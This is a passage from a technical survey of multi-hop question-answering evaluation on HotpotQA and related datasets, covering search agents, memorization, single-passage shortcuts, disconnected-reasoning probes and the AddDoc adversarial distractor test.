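IRCoT and ReAct rely on instructions and examples in the prompt, whereas Search-R1 (Jin et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to search. For each training question, the model reasons, searches and reads as often as it chooses, up to a limit. It receives a reward if its final answer exactly matches the reference, and training makes the choices that led to rewards more likely. Nobody has to label good queries or mark which passages the model should have found. But a model that answers correctly from memory after a useless search earns the same reward as one that found the evidence.

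In Fu and colleagues' comparison, Search-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B reached an exact match score of 43.3%, more than three times IRCoT's score with the same model. Search-R1 was trained on HotpotQA's training questions, so part of the gain may come from learning what the dataset's questions and short answers look like.

Fu and colleagues worked on the instability of such agents. When they ran agents based on Qwen2.5 twice on the same questions, the agents answered about as many questions correctly in only one run as in both, and sometimes more. Changing a single word in a query, for instance to a synonym, often produced very different search results. They therefore trained their agent to state a goal before each search and then judge whether the results met it. On HotpotQA, this clearly helped a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 40.4% compared with at most 32.4% for Search-R1. At 7 billion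 parameters, the scores were almost the same (43.7% and 43.3%).

In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the retriever as well as the agent. For each query the agent wrote, they collected 20 candidate passages and had a larger model rate how well each one answered the query. They also let the agent continue from each passage to see whether it reached the correct final answer. They gave this second test priority because a passage can be relevant to the current query and still lead the agent to a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, their agent scored 45.8% with the new retriever and 41.7% with E5, a standard dense retriever. The new retriever also reduced the number of searches.

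### Where HotpotQA scores stand in 2026

Studies that search Wikipedia use different versions of its text. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) uses the 5.23 million opening paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies. Liu and colleagues use a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia that dense-retrieval researchers had divided into about 21 million 100-word pieces. In *SimpleWikiSearch*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) complain that many papers leave out such details. They built a documented search environment from 7.2 million full articles as they stood in June 2026, and their agent can search and open pages for up to 20 rounds.

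| Source and model | Corpus | Questions | EM | F1 | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang, GPT-5.4 | June 2026 Wikipedia | 300 | | 63.4 | 87.7% |
| Xiong and Zhang, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 Wikipedia | 300 | | 60.8 | 79.0% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Qwen3.5-9B | June 2026 Wikipedia | 7,405 | | 55.2 | 69.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | December 2018 Wikipedia | HotpotQA | 45.8 | | |
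| *GRASP*, Gemini 3 Flash with IRCoT | Pool of 9,811 passages | 1,000 | 67.8 | 80.7 | |

None of these is an official full-wiki score. The highest F1 comes from the smallest corpus, where finding the second passage is much easier. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, has a lower F1 than the best system of 2019, but that system had trained on HotpotQA's short answers and searched the Wikipedia text the questions came from. GPT-5.4 had no such training and searched text almost nine years newer. The language model that judged the answers accepted paraphrases and correct answers inside longer replies, so the 87.7% it marked correct is a better estimate than F1 of how often GPT-5.4 was right.

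Even this estimate has a sampling error of about four points either way, because it comes from only 300 questions. The sample also seems to have been slightly easy, since Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.0% on it and 69.2% on all 7,405 development questions. On the other hand, the judge marked any answer that contradicted the reference as wrong, so HotpotQA's outdated and faulty reference answers lower the highest possible score.

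The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got some questions wrong because it didn't finish answering them. It averaged 5.2 searches per question, although two passages should be enough, and submitted no valid answer for 12% of the questions.

### Answering without searching

Current models can answer many HotpotQA questions without any passages. Gemini 3 Flash exactly matched 39.5% of reference answers without retrieval in *GRASP*. *Hi-Q* (2026) also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without passages and reported an exact match of 29.4% and an F1 of 39.7 on 1,000 questions. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-32B reached an exact match of only 12.4% and an F1 of 23.0 on 3,500 bridge questions.

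Some of this is guessing rather than memory. About a quarter of the questions compare two entities, and many of these have only two plausible answers, so guessing alone could produce an exact match on roughly a tenth of all questions. The Qwen3-32B test left out comparison questions, which probably explains part of its low score.

On HotpotQA, Gemini 3 Flash got 69% as many exact matches without retrieval as with a single search. On MuSiQue, a later multi-hop dataset designed to be harder to answer by shortcuts, its exact match score without retrieval was only 17.8%. *GRASP* attributes the difference partly to HotpotQA's wide circulation. A test without passages can't show whether a model learned the facts from Wikipedia or saw the questions and answers themselves, which have been public since 2018.

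Memorized facts also affect the search. A model that has memorized that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos can search for "bonobo" without reading the first passage. *Hi-Q* reports this behaviour in GPT-5 on MuSiQue, where the model's queries often included bridge entities that no search had returned. Retrieving all the passages is therefore weak evidence that a model used each one to find the next.

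*SynthWorlds* (2025) measures the advantage models get from memory. It pairs a corpus about real entities with a matching one that uses invented names, so both require the same reasoning but memory helps only with the first. Without passages, models scored about 20 points on multi-hop questions about the real entities and almost zero on the invented ones. Giving them passages from a single search widened the gap. IRCoT narrowed it by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but a substantial gap remained for both. Memory can also help on HotpotQA, because its entities are real and mostly well known, though *SynthWorlds* did not test HotpotQA questions.

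A study that credits a high HotpotQA score to a system's searching also needs the same model's score without retrieval and a record of the passages the system found.

### Harder search tests

Memory is one reason researchers now use other benchmarks alongside HotpotQA. Another, which *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) points out, is that its questions spell out the path to the answer. The wording of the Lomako question, for example, shows that the system must find the reserve, then the animal, then its former name, so the system has to carry out these steps but not discover them.

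Questions in BrowseComp, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, instead describe a hidden target through a set of clues, none of which has to be a good starting point. BrowseComp-Plus pairs such questions with a fixed collection of documents, so that different agents search the same text. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, and that each question needs 6.1 documents on average. The collection is far smaller than Wikipedia, so the difficulty lies mainly in the questions and in documents chosen to look relevant. Models also get less help from memory. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) found that the model it tested had no usable knowledge of BrowseComp-Plus answers, whereas on KILT, a collection of tasks that includes HotpotQA, most of the model's correct answers did not depend on retrieval.

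Agents have improved quickly on this test too. With BM25 search, GPT-5 answered 58.3% of the questions correctly in the benchmark's original 2025 setup, and GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% in a newer one. Hamidi Rad and colleagues raised this to 90.5% by splitting each question into about ten clues and searching for each clue before the agent began its own search. On 200 questions from MultiHop-RAG, which are worded more like HotpotQA's, the same step helped GPT-5.5 answer only one more question correctly, raising its accuracy from 81.0% to 81.5%.

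Few of the remaining errors on BrowseComp-Plus were retrieval failures. Of GPT-5.5's 79 wrong answers, only 3 were on questions where no search returned a document containing the answer. In 53 cases, a search returned such a document but the agent never opened or cited one. In the other 23, the agent opened or cited one and still answered wrongly.

*Demystifying Deep Search* also removes the clues. Its 200 questions ask only for a fact, such as who someone's father is, and its version of Wikipedia hides each entity in the chain until the agent has visited the page before it. The benchmark also excludes questions that a strong model could answer from memory.

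These benchmarks test search better than HotpotQA does, but they are less convenient for experiments on misleading text. A BrowseComp-Plus question costs about $0.55 to run with GPT-5.5 and may depend on half a dozen documents. A HotpotQA question usually has two known gold passages, so an experimenter can alter or contradict one of them and check whether the answer changes.

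## How many HotpotQA questions can be answered from one passage

Altering one gold passage tests a model's reading only if the answer depends on that passage, and for many HotpotQA questions it doesn't. The Lomako question takes two hops when a system has to search all of Wikipedia. But in the distractor setting, the ten supplied paragraphs are mostly about nature reserves and islands, and only one is about an animal. A reader looking for an animal's former name can find "pygmy chimpanzee" in that paragraph without learning what lives in the reserve.

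### Reading one paragraph at a time

In 2019, Min and colleagues tested how well a model could answer HotpotQA questions by reading one paragraph at a time. Their BERT model read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, so nothing in one paragraph could affect how it read another. For each paragraph, it proposed an answer and scored how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score. The model reached an F1 of 67.08 on the development set, almost nine points above the 2018 baseline. The best system on the leaderboard at the time scored 69.76 on the test set.

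People can also answer many bridge questions without the first-hop passage. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. Those who saw all ten passages scored 87.37 F1, while another group, who saw the eight distractors and only the gold passage containing the answer, scored 82.06. The study didn't test whether people could answer without that gold passage.

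Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with single sentences. Their model compared each sentence with the question separately, then picked the best match. The chosen sentence contained the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One of their examples asks for the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. A reader is supposed to learn first that the company is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence containing the answer, Delhi, describes "a hotel company with its head office in" that city, which matches the question almost word for word. The 57.2% probably overestimates how many questions can be answered this way, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, particularly if the sentence contains several plausible answers.

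Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by mixing the answer with nine names drawn at random from the paragraphs. A model given only the question and the options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for one also given the paragraphs, so a high score on this version is weak evidence that a model uses the paragraphs.

### Why one passage is often enough

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the supplied paragraphs into account.

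| Type | Share | Example | What the reader can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? | Several universities appear, so the reader has to know which was his |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in "Kiss and Tell" hold? | Only one paragraph describes an actress with a government position |
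| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | The company had only one founder |
| Single-hop | 8% | When did Poison release the album "Shut Up, Make Love"? | One sentence contains everything |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% | | |

The Corliss Archer question is meant to be answered by reading the paragraph on the film, which identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and then the paragraph on Temple. A reader can instead skip the film and look for any actress who held a government position. This works only because none of the other eight paragraphs describes another such actress. If one described an actress who had become an ambassador, the reader would need to know which of the two played Corliss Archer.

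Such a shortcut also hides errors in the first passage. If an experimenter changed the film paragraph to name another actress, a model that never uses that paragraph would still answer correctly, and would seem robust to false text when it had only skipped it.

The Kaiser Ventures question differs because the shortcut is in the question itself. Someone who finds the company's founder can ignore the rest of the description, no matter what the other paragraphs contain.

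Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The Corliss Archer question becomes "What government position was held", which is enough to find the answer if only one paragraph mentions such a position. The one-paragraph model's F1 fell by only 15 points, to 52.13.

By this count, 27% of bridge questions need both passages, yet people scored only about five points lower without the first one. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since a reader who has never heard of Hefferline will sometimes pick the right city when there are only two or three universities to choose from.

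Comparison questions are harder to answer from one passage. Using automatic rules, Min and colleagues found that 45% of them always need both passages, as when a question asks whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Another 36% need both only for some answers. For example, if Hot Rod weren't a magazine, its passage alone would be enough to answer whether Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People are both magazines. Only 17% always need just one passage. The one-paragraph model had an F1 of 70.54 on these, but 54.46 and 56.16 on the first two groups, which is close to chance for questions with two plausible answers.

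Later papers sometimes overgeneralize these figures. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that nearly 61% of HotpotQA's multi-hop questions need only single-hop reasoning. That number appears to be the sum of the 35% and 26% in the table, which come from 100 bridge questions in the distractor setting. A rough estimate for the whole dataset must also include the 8% of plainly single-hop questions and weight comparison questions at about a fifth. This gives 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 17%, or about 59%, which happens to be close to the reported figure. Because the sample is so small, the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

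### Harder distractors from real Wikipedia text

To test whether better distractors would solve the problem, Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question by TF-IDF and selected the eight that their one-paragraph model rated most likely to contain an answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. They then repeated the test with only paragraphs about the same type of entity as the gold passages, such as people, to block the shortcut in the Corliss Archer question.

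| Distractors in the test | F1, trained on original distractors | F1, trained on harder distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Chosen to fool the model | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Chosen to fool the model, same entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The first column overstates how well the distractors worked. The model lost 20 points, and 26 with matching entity types, but most of that drop came from distractors unlike those it had trained on. When Min and colleagues chose distractors for the training questions in the same way and retrained the model, it recovered about two thirds of the loss. The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it could not have learned to combine passages. It had learned other ways of recognising the right paragraph, and the questions remained answerable from one passage.

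The remaining seven-point gap is also not a reliable count of the questions that now needed two hops, because the retrained model did no better on the original distractors. A lower score with new distractors therefore shows that a particular model is fragile, but to show that the questions now require both passages, researchers also have to train a one-passage model on the new distractors and find that it still fails. The same applies to distractors that researchers write for the purpose.

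### How much the full-wiki setting helps

One objection is that these findings concern the distractor setting, and most shortcuts should disappear when a system has to search all of Wikipedia. Wikipedia describes many actresses who held government positions, for example, so questions with weak distractors may need both hops when the search covers all of it. If all of those questions did, the estimated share answerable from one passage would fall from 59% to about 31%, because only the redundant and plainly single-hop questions would remain.

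The 2019 scores partly support this. The one-paragraph model was less than three points behind the best system in the distractor setting but ten points behind in the full-wiki setting, where it scored 38.40. Retrieval failures caused some of the full-wiki gap, however. When the same model was given the gold passages along with 500 retrieved ones, it kept most of its score from the distractor setting. The retrieved passages shared words with the question, but they may not have included one about another actress turned diplomat.

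Full-wiki search mostly shifts the first hop from the reader to the retriever, which usually can't find the paragraph on Temple without her name. The reader still gets only five or ten passages, and perhaps only one is about an actress with a government position. A correct full-wiki answer is therefore stronger evidence that the whole system made both hops than that the reader did. Studies that search about 10,000 passages are an intermediate case, because that pool contains far fewer other actresses who could fit the question than Wikipedia does.

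### Removing a passage, or splitting the question

The one-paragraph model shows that shortcuts exist, but not how much an ordinary model relies on them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a probe to measure this, named after "disconnected reasoning". The model answers each question twice, once without the first gold passage and once without the second, and the probe keeps the model's more confident answer. If that answer is right, and the model was also right with all the passages, the probe counts the success as disconnected reasoning, because the model never needed both gold passages at once. With F1, the probe compares the kept answer's score with the model's score on all the passages, and counts the lower one as disconnected reasoning.

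XLNet, a 2019 language model that reads all ten paragraphs together, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the passages, accounted for all but 17.5 points of this. It also accounted for all but about 17.5 points of the much weaker 2018 baseline's score, so most of the progress between the two models came from better disconnected reasoning. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the probe on a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. Its score barely changed, as it should if the probe works.

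They also trained XLNet on the probe, so it never saw both gold passages together. It still identified the gold passages with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. So the evidence scores that many later studies dropped would not have shown whether a model connected the facts.

To reduce disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues paired each question with versions that lacked one gold passage. A model earned credit only if it recognised which versions had enough information. This lowered the F1 that XLNet could get by such reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

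A model may connect the remaining passage with a fact it learned in training, and the probe counts this as disconnected reasoning even though the model made both hops. The paper that introduced the probe acknowledges this weakness, which was a smaller concern with XLNet than it is with today's models.

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether systems that answer a multi-hop question can also answer its parts. They left the passages unchanged and split each of 1,000 bridge questions from the development set into two sub-questions, which a person checked, to make a set called SubQA. In their example, the full question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promotional song for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The first sub-question asks for the film, "End of Days", and the second asks in what year the band performed the song for "End of Days". A model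 correctly answers 1999 to the full question but names the film as "True Lies". It probably got the year by matching "Guns N' Roses" to a nearby year in the text.

Tang and colleagues tested three leading models of the time. Scored by exact match, the models got at least one sub-question wrong on between 49.8% and 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly. With a more lenient score, their results give 38% to 49%. Even this lower range includes cases that don't look like shortcuts, such as when a model answers the whole question but fails the second sub-question, which has the same answer. The typical shortcut pattern, in which the model gets only the first sub-question wrong, accounted for 22% to 25% of correct answers on the lenient score. The annotators had already removed questions that didn't need two hops, so these models were taking shortcuts even on questions that people considered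 multi-hop.

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) repeated both tests on Llama-2-13B, an open language model from 2023 that they had not trained on HotpotQA. It answered 10.7% of the SubQA questions correctly despite getting a sub-question wrong, which was about a fifth of its correct answers. This is lower than for the 2019 models, partly because Bhuiya and colleagues accepted any answer with an F1 above 0.5.

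Llama-2-13B more often failed in the opposite way, answering both sub-questions correctly but getting the whole question wrong in 25% of cases, compared with 3% to 5% for the older models. The older models were trained on HotpotQA's long questions, which probably helped them. On the DiRe probe, Llama-2-13B had an F1 of 44.2, compared with 68.7 with all the passages. The scores come from sets of different sizes, so the gap is approximate, but the model clearly answered many questions without the linking passage.

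### Two datasets built in response

2WikiMultiHopQA combines Wikipedia with Wikidata, a database of facts about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated its 192,606 questions from templates. For example, a template joins two facts, the distributor of the film "La La Land" and that distributor's founder, into a question about who founded the company that distributed the film. Other questions use one of 28 logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a grandfather.

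For questions that follow a link, Ho and colleagues required the first paragraph to mention the bridge entity but not the answer. They discarded comparison templates that were answerable from one passage under Min and colleagues' categories, and chose distractors about the same types of entity as the gold passages.

A BERT model that read one paragraph at a time had an F1 of 55.9 on Ho and colleagues' new dataset, compared with 64.6 in their test on HotpotQA. But the templates alone did not make the questions multi-hop. When the team ran a single-hop model on all the questions, its average F1 was 86.7. They put the 154,878 questions it solved, 80% of the total, into the training data and drew the development and test sets from the rest. This filtering, as well as the design of the questions, made the test sets harder.

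Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions in five existing datasets. They joined two questions when the answer to the first was an entity named in the second. They then hid that name and dropped the pair if a trained model could still answer the second question from ten paragraphs, because this meant the first hop was unnecessary. They also dropped pairs whose first question a model could answer with no passage. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived. Crowd workers then rewrote the chains of two to four hops as natural questions.

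One HotpotQA question that would have failed this check asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of "Armageddon in Retrospect". A reader can answer it without first identifying the author, Kurt Vonnegut, because the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel.

Longer reasoning chains would not have been enough to prevent shortcuts. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and can answer the last step without the others with probability r. If the steps are independent, the model completes all k steps with probability at most pᵏ. With p = 0.9, the full chain works 81% of the time for two steps but only 66% for four, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is worse than the two-step chain and better than the four-step one. Adding steps therefore favors the shortcut unless the dataset's makers also lower r.

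The distractors in MuSiQue come from the gold passages of other questions. When Trivedi and colleagues took them from all of Wikipedia instead, a model that never saw the question could identify the gold passages with an F1 of 66.4. With MuSiQue's own distractors, the score was zero. Passages that people choose for writing questions evidently differ from ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs in ways a model can learn. HotpotQA has the same flaw, and this difference may be one of the cues that helped the one-paragraph model recover after retraining.

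Trivedi and colleagues then compared all three datasets, training the same kinds of model on 20,000 questions from each.

| What the model can use (answer F1) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph and the question | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question without any paragraph | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Both gold passages, but never together (DiRe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

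By these measures, MuSiQue removed about half of the shortcuts, while 2WikiMultiHopQA was little better than HotpotQA. A model could score 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA without seeing the question. The filter on connected pairs accounted for much of MuSiQue's improvement, since leaving it out raised the one-paragraph score from 32.0 to 59.2. Keeping similar questions from appearing in both the training and test sets had an even larger effect, since the one-paragraph score was 85.1 with an ordinary random split.

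### What current models do without the evidence

Some recent papers still assume that multi-hop datasets work as their designers intended. *ParallelSearch* (2025), for example, says that 2WikiMultiHopQA ensures every question requires multi-hop reasoning. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions in these datasets do require it, using three current models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The test used 300 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 790 from MuSiQue.

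The behavioral necessity rate is the share of evidence removals after which a model no longer gives the right answer. The test uses questions that the model answered correctly with all the text, removes the evidence for one step at a time, and repeats the question. If the model can still answer a two-step question without the first step's evidence, but not without the second's, that question counts as 50%. The control removes a similar amount of background text instead.

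| Average of three models | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with all the text | 81.2% | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| Correct without one step's evidence | 69.7% | 74.5% | 65.4% |
| Correct without some background text | 81.5% | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| Removals that stopped a correct answer | 16.6% | 17.0% | 27.4% |

On HotpotQA, five out of six removals did not change a correct answer. MuSiQue does better, but by a much smaller margin than the 2021 comparison suggests.

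The shortcuts of 2019 can't explain all of this, because they work only when the passage that contains the answer is present. The 16.6% is an average over the steps of each question, so even if every failure on a two-step question came from removing the evidence for the last step, those removals would have stopped only about a third of correct answers. In the other cases, the answer might have come from the model's training, a guess on a comparison question, or a sentence that the annotators hadn't marked.

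Memory probably accounts for much of the models' ability to answer when evidence is missing. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions with invented entities, split some facts across several sentences, and added complete but false chains of evidence leading to other answers. Removing one step's evidence then stopped 94.4% of correct answers, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions when given all the text. Because the two versions differ in all these ways, the rise from 27.4% to 94.4% doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. The results do show that current models can follow the whole chain when they have no other way to answer.

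## Altered copies of the answer passage: the AddDoc test

Removing evidence shows whether a model needs it. In 2019, Jiang and Bansal instead added text to test whether a model given both gold passages follows the chain from one to the other or simply matches the question's words with the words near the answer.

One of Jiang and Bansal's examples asks what title the IFFHS, a football statistics body, gave the father of goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel in 1992. A reader is supposed to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel first, but can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", just by looking for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", because no other paragraph mentions such a vote. They found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions (52%) drawn at random from the development set. That is lower than the 69% of bridge questions that Min and colleagues judged answerable from one passage, but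 both samples were small.

A second passage about a 1992 IFFHS vote, with a different winner and a different title, would expose a model that takes this shortcut. The model would have two matching sentences and no way to choose between them, whereas a model that had identified Peter Schmeichel could ignore the new one. Jiang and Bansal's AddDoc procedure writes such passages automatically.

### How the copy is made

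The question about Sachin Warrier's former employer has the same weakness. None of its eight distractors contains the word "headquarter", so a reader can find Mumbai without learning who employed Warrier. AddDoc turns the gold passage on Tata Consultancy Services into this:

| | Gold passage | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Tata Consultancy Services | Valencia Street Circuit |
| Business | Indian multinational IT company | Indian multinational IT company |
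| Headquarters | Mumbai, Maharashtra | Delhi, Maharashtra |
| Parent | Tata Group | Valencia Group |

The program first replaces the answer, "Mumbai". It searches the word's ten nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words with similar uses close together, and picks one that shares no more than three consecutive letters with the original. If it finds none, it takes a random answer from elsewhere in HotpotQA. In a longer answer it changes only one word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender". Because the altered answer can share words with the original, Jiang and Bansal report exact match instead of F1.

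The copy now puts Tata's headquarters in Delhi, which contradicts the gold passage. The program then replaces every occurrence of the passage's title in the copy with the title of a random HotpotQA passage, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit". It also replaces the title of the other gold passage if the copy mentions it. Warrier's own passage still gives his employer as Tata, and nothing connects him with a company called Valencia Street Circuit, so Mumbai remains the only correct answer.

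The new title would otherwise appear in only one of the ten passages, and a model could learn during training to dismiss any passage with such a title. For each copy, the program therefore adds a companion passage that also contains the new title. When Jiang and Bansal left out the companions, their own models did not seem to exploit this cue, but they kept the step in case later models did. Every added passage replaces a distractor, so the total stays at ten. The main experiment used four copies for each gold passage containing the answer, so the copies and their companions would fill all eight distractor places.

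Replacing titles works only if a title links the two gold passages. In the Mother Love Bone question, Andrew Wood links them, but neither passage is about him. An altered copy of the "Return to Olympus" paragraph would have a new album title and a new band, but Wood would still be the singer, so the question would have two answers. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples by hand and found no contradictions, so such cases must be uncommon, although a sample of 50 can't rule out a rate of a few percent.

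The copies also show signs of alteration. Delhi is not in the state of Maharashtra, and Valencia Street Circuit is a motor-racing track in Spain. The companion passages disguise a title's rarity but not its mismatch with the text below it. This mismatch mattered little for a 2019 model with almost no knowledge of India or motor racing, but it matters more for a language model trained on much of the web.

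### What the copies did to the models of 2019

Jiang and Bansal tested a model much like the 2018 baseline, with and without training on supporting facts, and a two-hop model of their own.

| Exact match (%) | Original passages | Altered copies added | Original passages, after adversarial training | Altered copies added, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
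| Baseline, trained on supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop model, trained on supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

With ordinary training, the baseline lost more than a third of its score. The table shows an overall fall of 15.7 points, but Jiang and Bansal left comparison questions unchanged. These make up a fifth of the development set, so the score on bridge questions fell by about 20 points.

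Training on supporting facts reduced the overall loss to 9.1 points. Jiang and Bansal argue that a model that has to mark the evidence must also find the first hop. That is plausible, but Trivedi and colleagues showed with their DiRe probe that a model can mark the evidence without connecting the passages, so the extra training may partly have taught the baseline to recognise gold passages by other features.

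On questions that the baseline with supporting-fact training had previously answered correctly, 96.3% of its new errors included text from at least one altered copy. Some of these errors weren't the planted answer, however. The model predicted the first and last words of its answer separately, so it could choose them from different copies and return a span running across several passages. Some of the errors therefore came from a weakness of this type of model, which models that write their answers word by word don't share.

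When a question needs only one passage, a correct answer under the AddDoc attack is no evidence that the model connected two. For example, one question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and the passage on "The Babadook" names her as director, says the film was her debut and names the producers. An altered copy that kept Kent's name would contradict the original, while a copy without it would no longer match the question.

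### A model with two steps

The two-hop model reads the passages twice and gives different weights to the question's words each time. For the Schmeichel question, it should focus first on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" and then on the vote. Jiang and Bansal also trained it to point to the bridge entity after the first step.

The two-hop model scored 8 points more than the plain baseline on the altered passages, but it was already 5 points ahead on the original ones. When both models had supporting-fact training, the two-hop model did worse than the baseline on the altered passages (32.30 against 34.00). These results don't show that building two steps into a model makes it follow the chain. Much of the benefit came from training on bridge entities. Without that training, the model scored 4.4 points lower on the original passages and 2.9 points lower on the altered ones.

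The altered copies affected a second design less. In *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2019), Jiang and Bansal built a model from small modules, such as one that finds an entity and one that moves from that entity to the next fact. A controller reads each question and decides which modules to use and in what order. The model's score fell only from 50.13% to 44.70%. However, they fitted the controller on the development set, which is also where this test's questions come from, so both scores may be somewhat too high.

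### Learning to ignore the copies

For adversarial training, Jiang and Bansal made altered versions of the training questions, with other titles and false answers, and added 40% of them to the normal training data. This raised the baseline's score on the adversarial test from 26.67% to 37.65%, or from 34.00% to 44.65% with supporting facts. After this training, the baseline with supporting facts scored only half a point lower with the altered passages than without them. The modular network scored almost the same with them (49.25%) as without them (49.33%).

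The improvement did not depend on where the copies were placed. Putting them before the other passages instead of at random positions changed the scores by less than half a point. Doubling the copies from four to eight lowered the scores of the four models in the table by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

The models might have learned to follow the chain or to recognise an altered copy. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model also recovered much of its loss after retraining on harder distractors, even though it could not combine passages. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the AddDoc data without showing it both gold passages together, and it still reached an F1 of 47 on a joint score for answers and supporting sentences. The figure was 36 on their own altered version of HotpotQA, which also requires a model to recognise when evidence is missing. Combining the two methods lowered it to 33. AddDoc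 therefore allowed more disconnected reasoning than a method that removes evidence, though each blocked some shortcuts that the other did not.

### Larger models in 2020

*Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) ran Jiang and Bansal's test on several versions of RoBERTa, an improved form of BERT. It also reported scores for SAE and HGN, two leading HotpotQA systems.

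| Answer F1 | Original passages | Altered copies added |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained only on single-hop questions | 66.7 | 63.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on HotpotQA | 77.0 | 65.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained on HotpotQA, with answers to sub-questions | 80.1 | 76.2 |
| SAE | 80.2 | 61.1 |
| HGN | 82.2 | about 78.9 |

The first two rows are the most informative. Both models read each paragraph separately, so neither could follow a chain from one passage to another. Training on HotpotQA added 10 points on the original passages but only 1.5 when the altered copies were present, so most of what the second model gained from it evidently did not help against the copies. The first model had far less of this training and lost only 3 points, so a model can lose little on AddDoc without doing any multi-hop reasoning.

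In the third row, another model splits the question into simpler ones, and a single-hop model finds a sentence that answers each. RoBERTa receives those sentences along with the question. For the Warrier question, the sentences could supply the name of his employer, which a reader needs to reject the copies. Better scores on the original test did not guarantee this kind of robustness. SAE scored 3 points higher than ordinary RoBERTa on that test but 4 points lower under attack.

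### Language models ignore the copies

In 2024, Bhuiya and colleagues gave the first 2,000 AddDoc questions to three open language models that they had not trained on HotpotQA, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Llama-2-13B had an F1 of 50.3 on the original passages and 51.7 with the altered copies. Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0. With 2,000 questions, rises this small could easily be due to chance. The new set of passages may also have been slightly easier, because the copies and the passages added with them had replaced the original distractors.

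F1 can obscure some errors because it gives partial credit for shared words, but many false answers, such as Delhi, share no word with the correct one. If the models had chosen these often, their scores would have fallen. The passages that lowered the 2019 baseline's score by more than a third had no visible effect on these models' scores on average.

Bhuiya and colleagues attribute this to the copies having no name in common with the other passages. That isn't quite accurate, because each companion passage repeats its copy's title. But the copy has no link to the part of the question about Warrier, and a language model may detect this even without working out the whole chain.

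The model could also reject the copy without reading it carefully. It may have learned in training that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai, or that Delhi isn't in Maharashtra, or it may assign a low probability to an IT company being named after a racetrack. Rerunning the test with consistent copies about invented companies would separate these explanations from careful reading, but nobody has done this.

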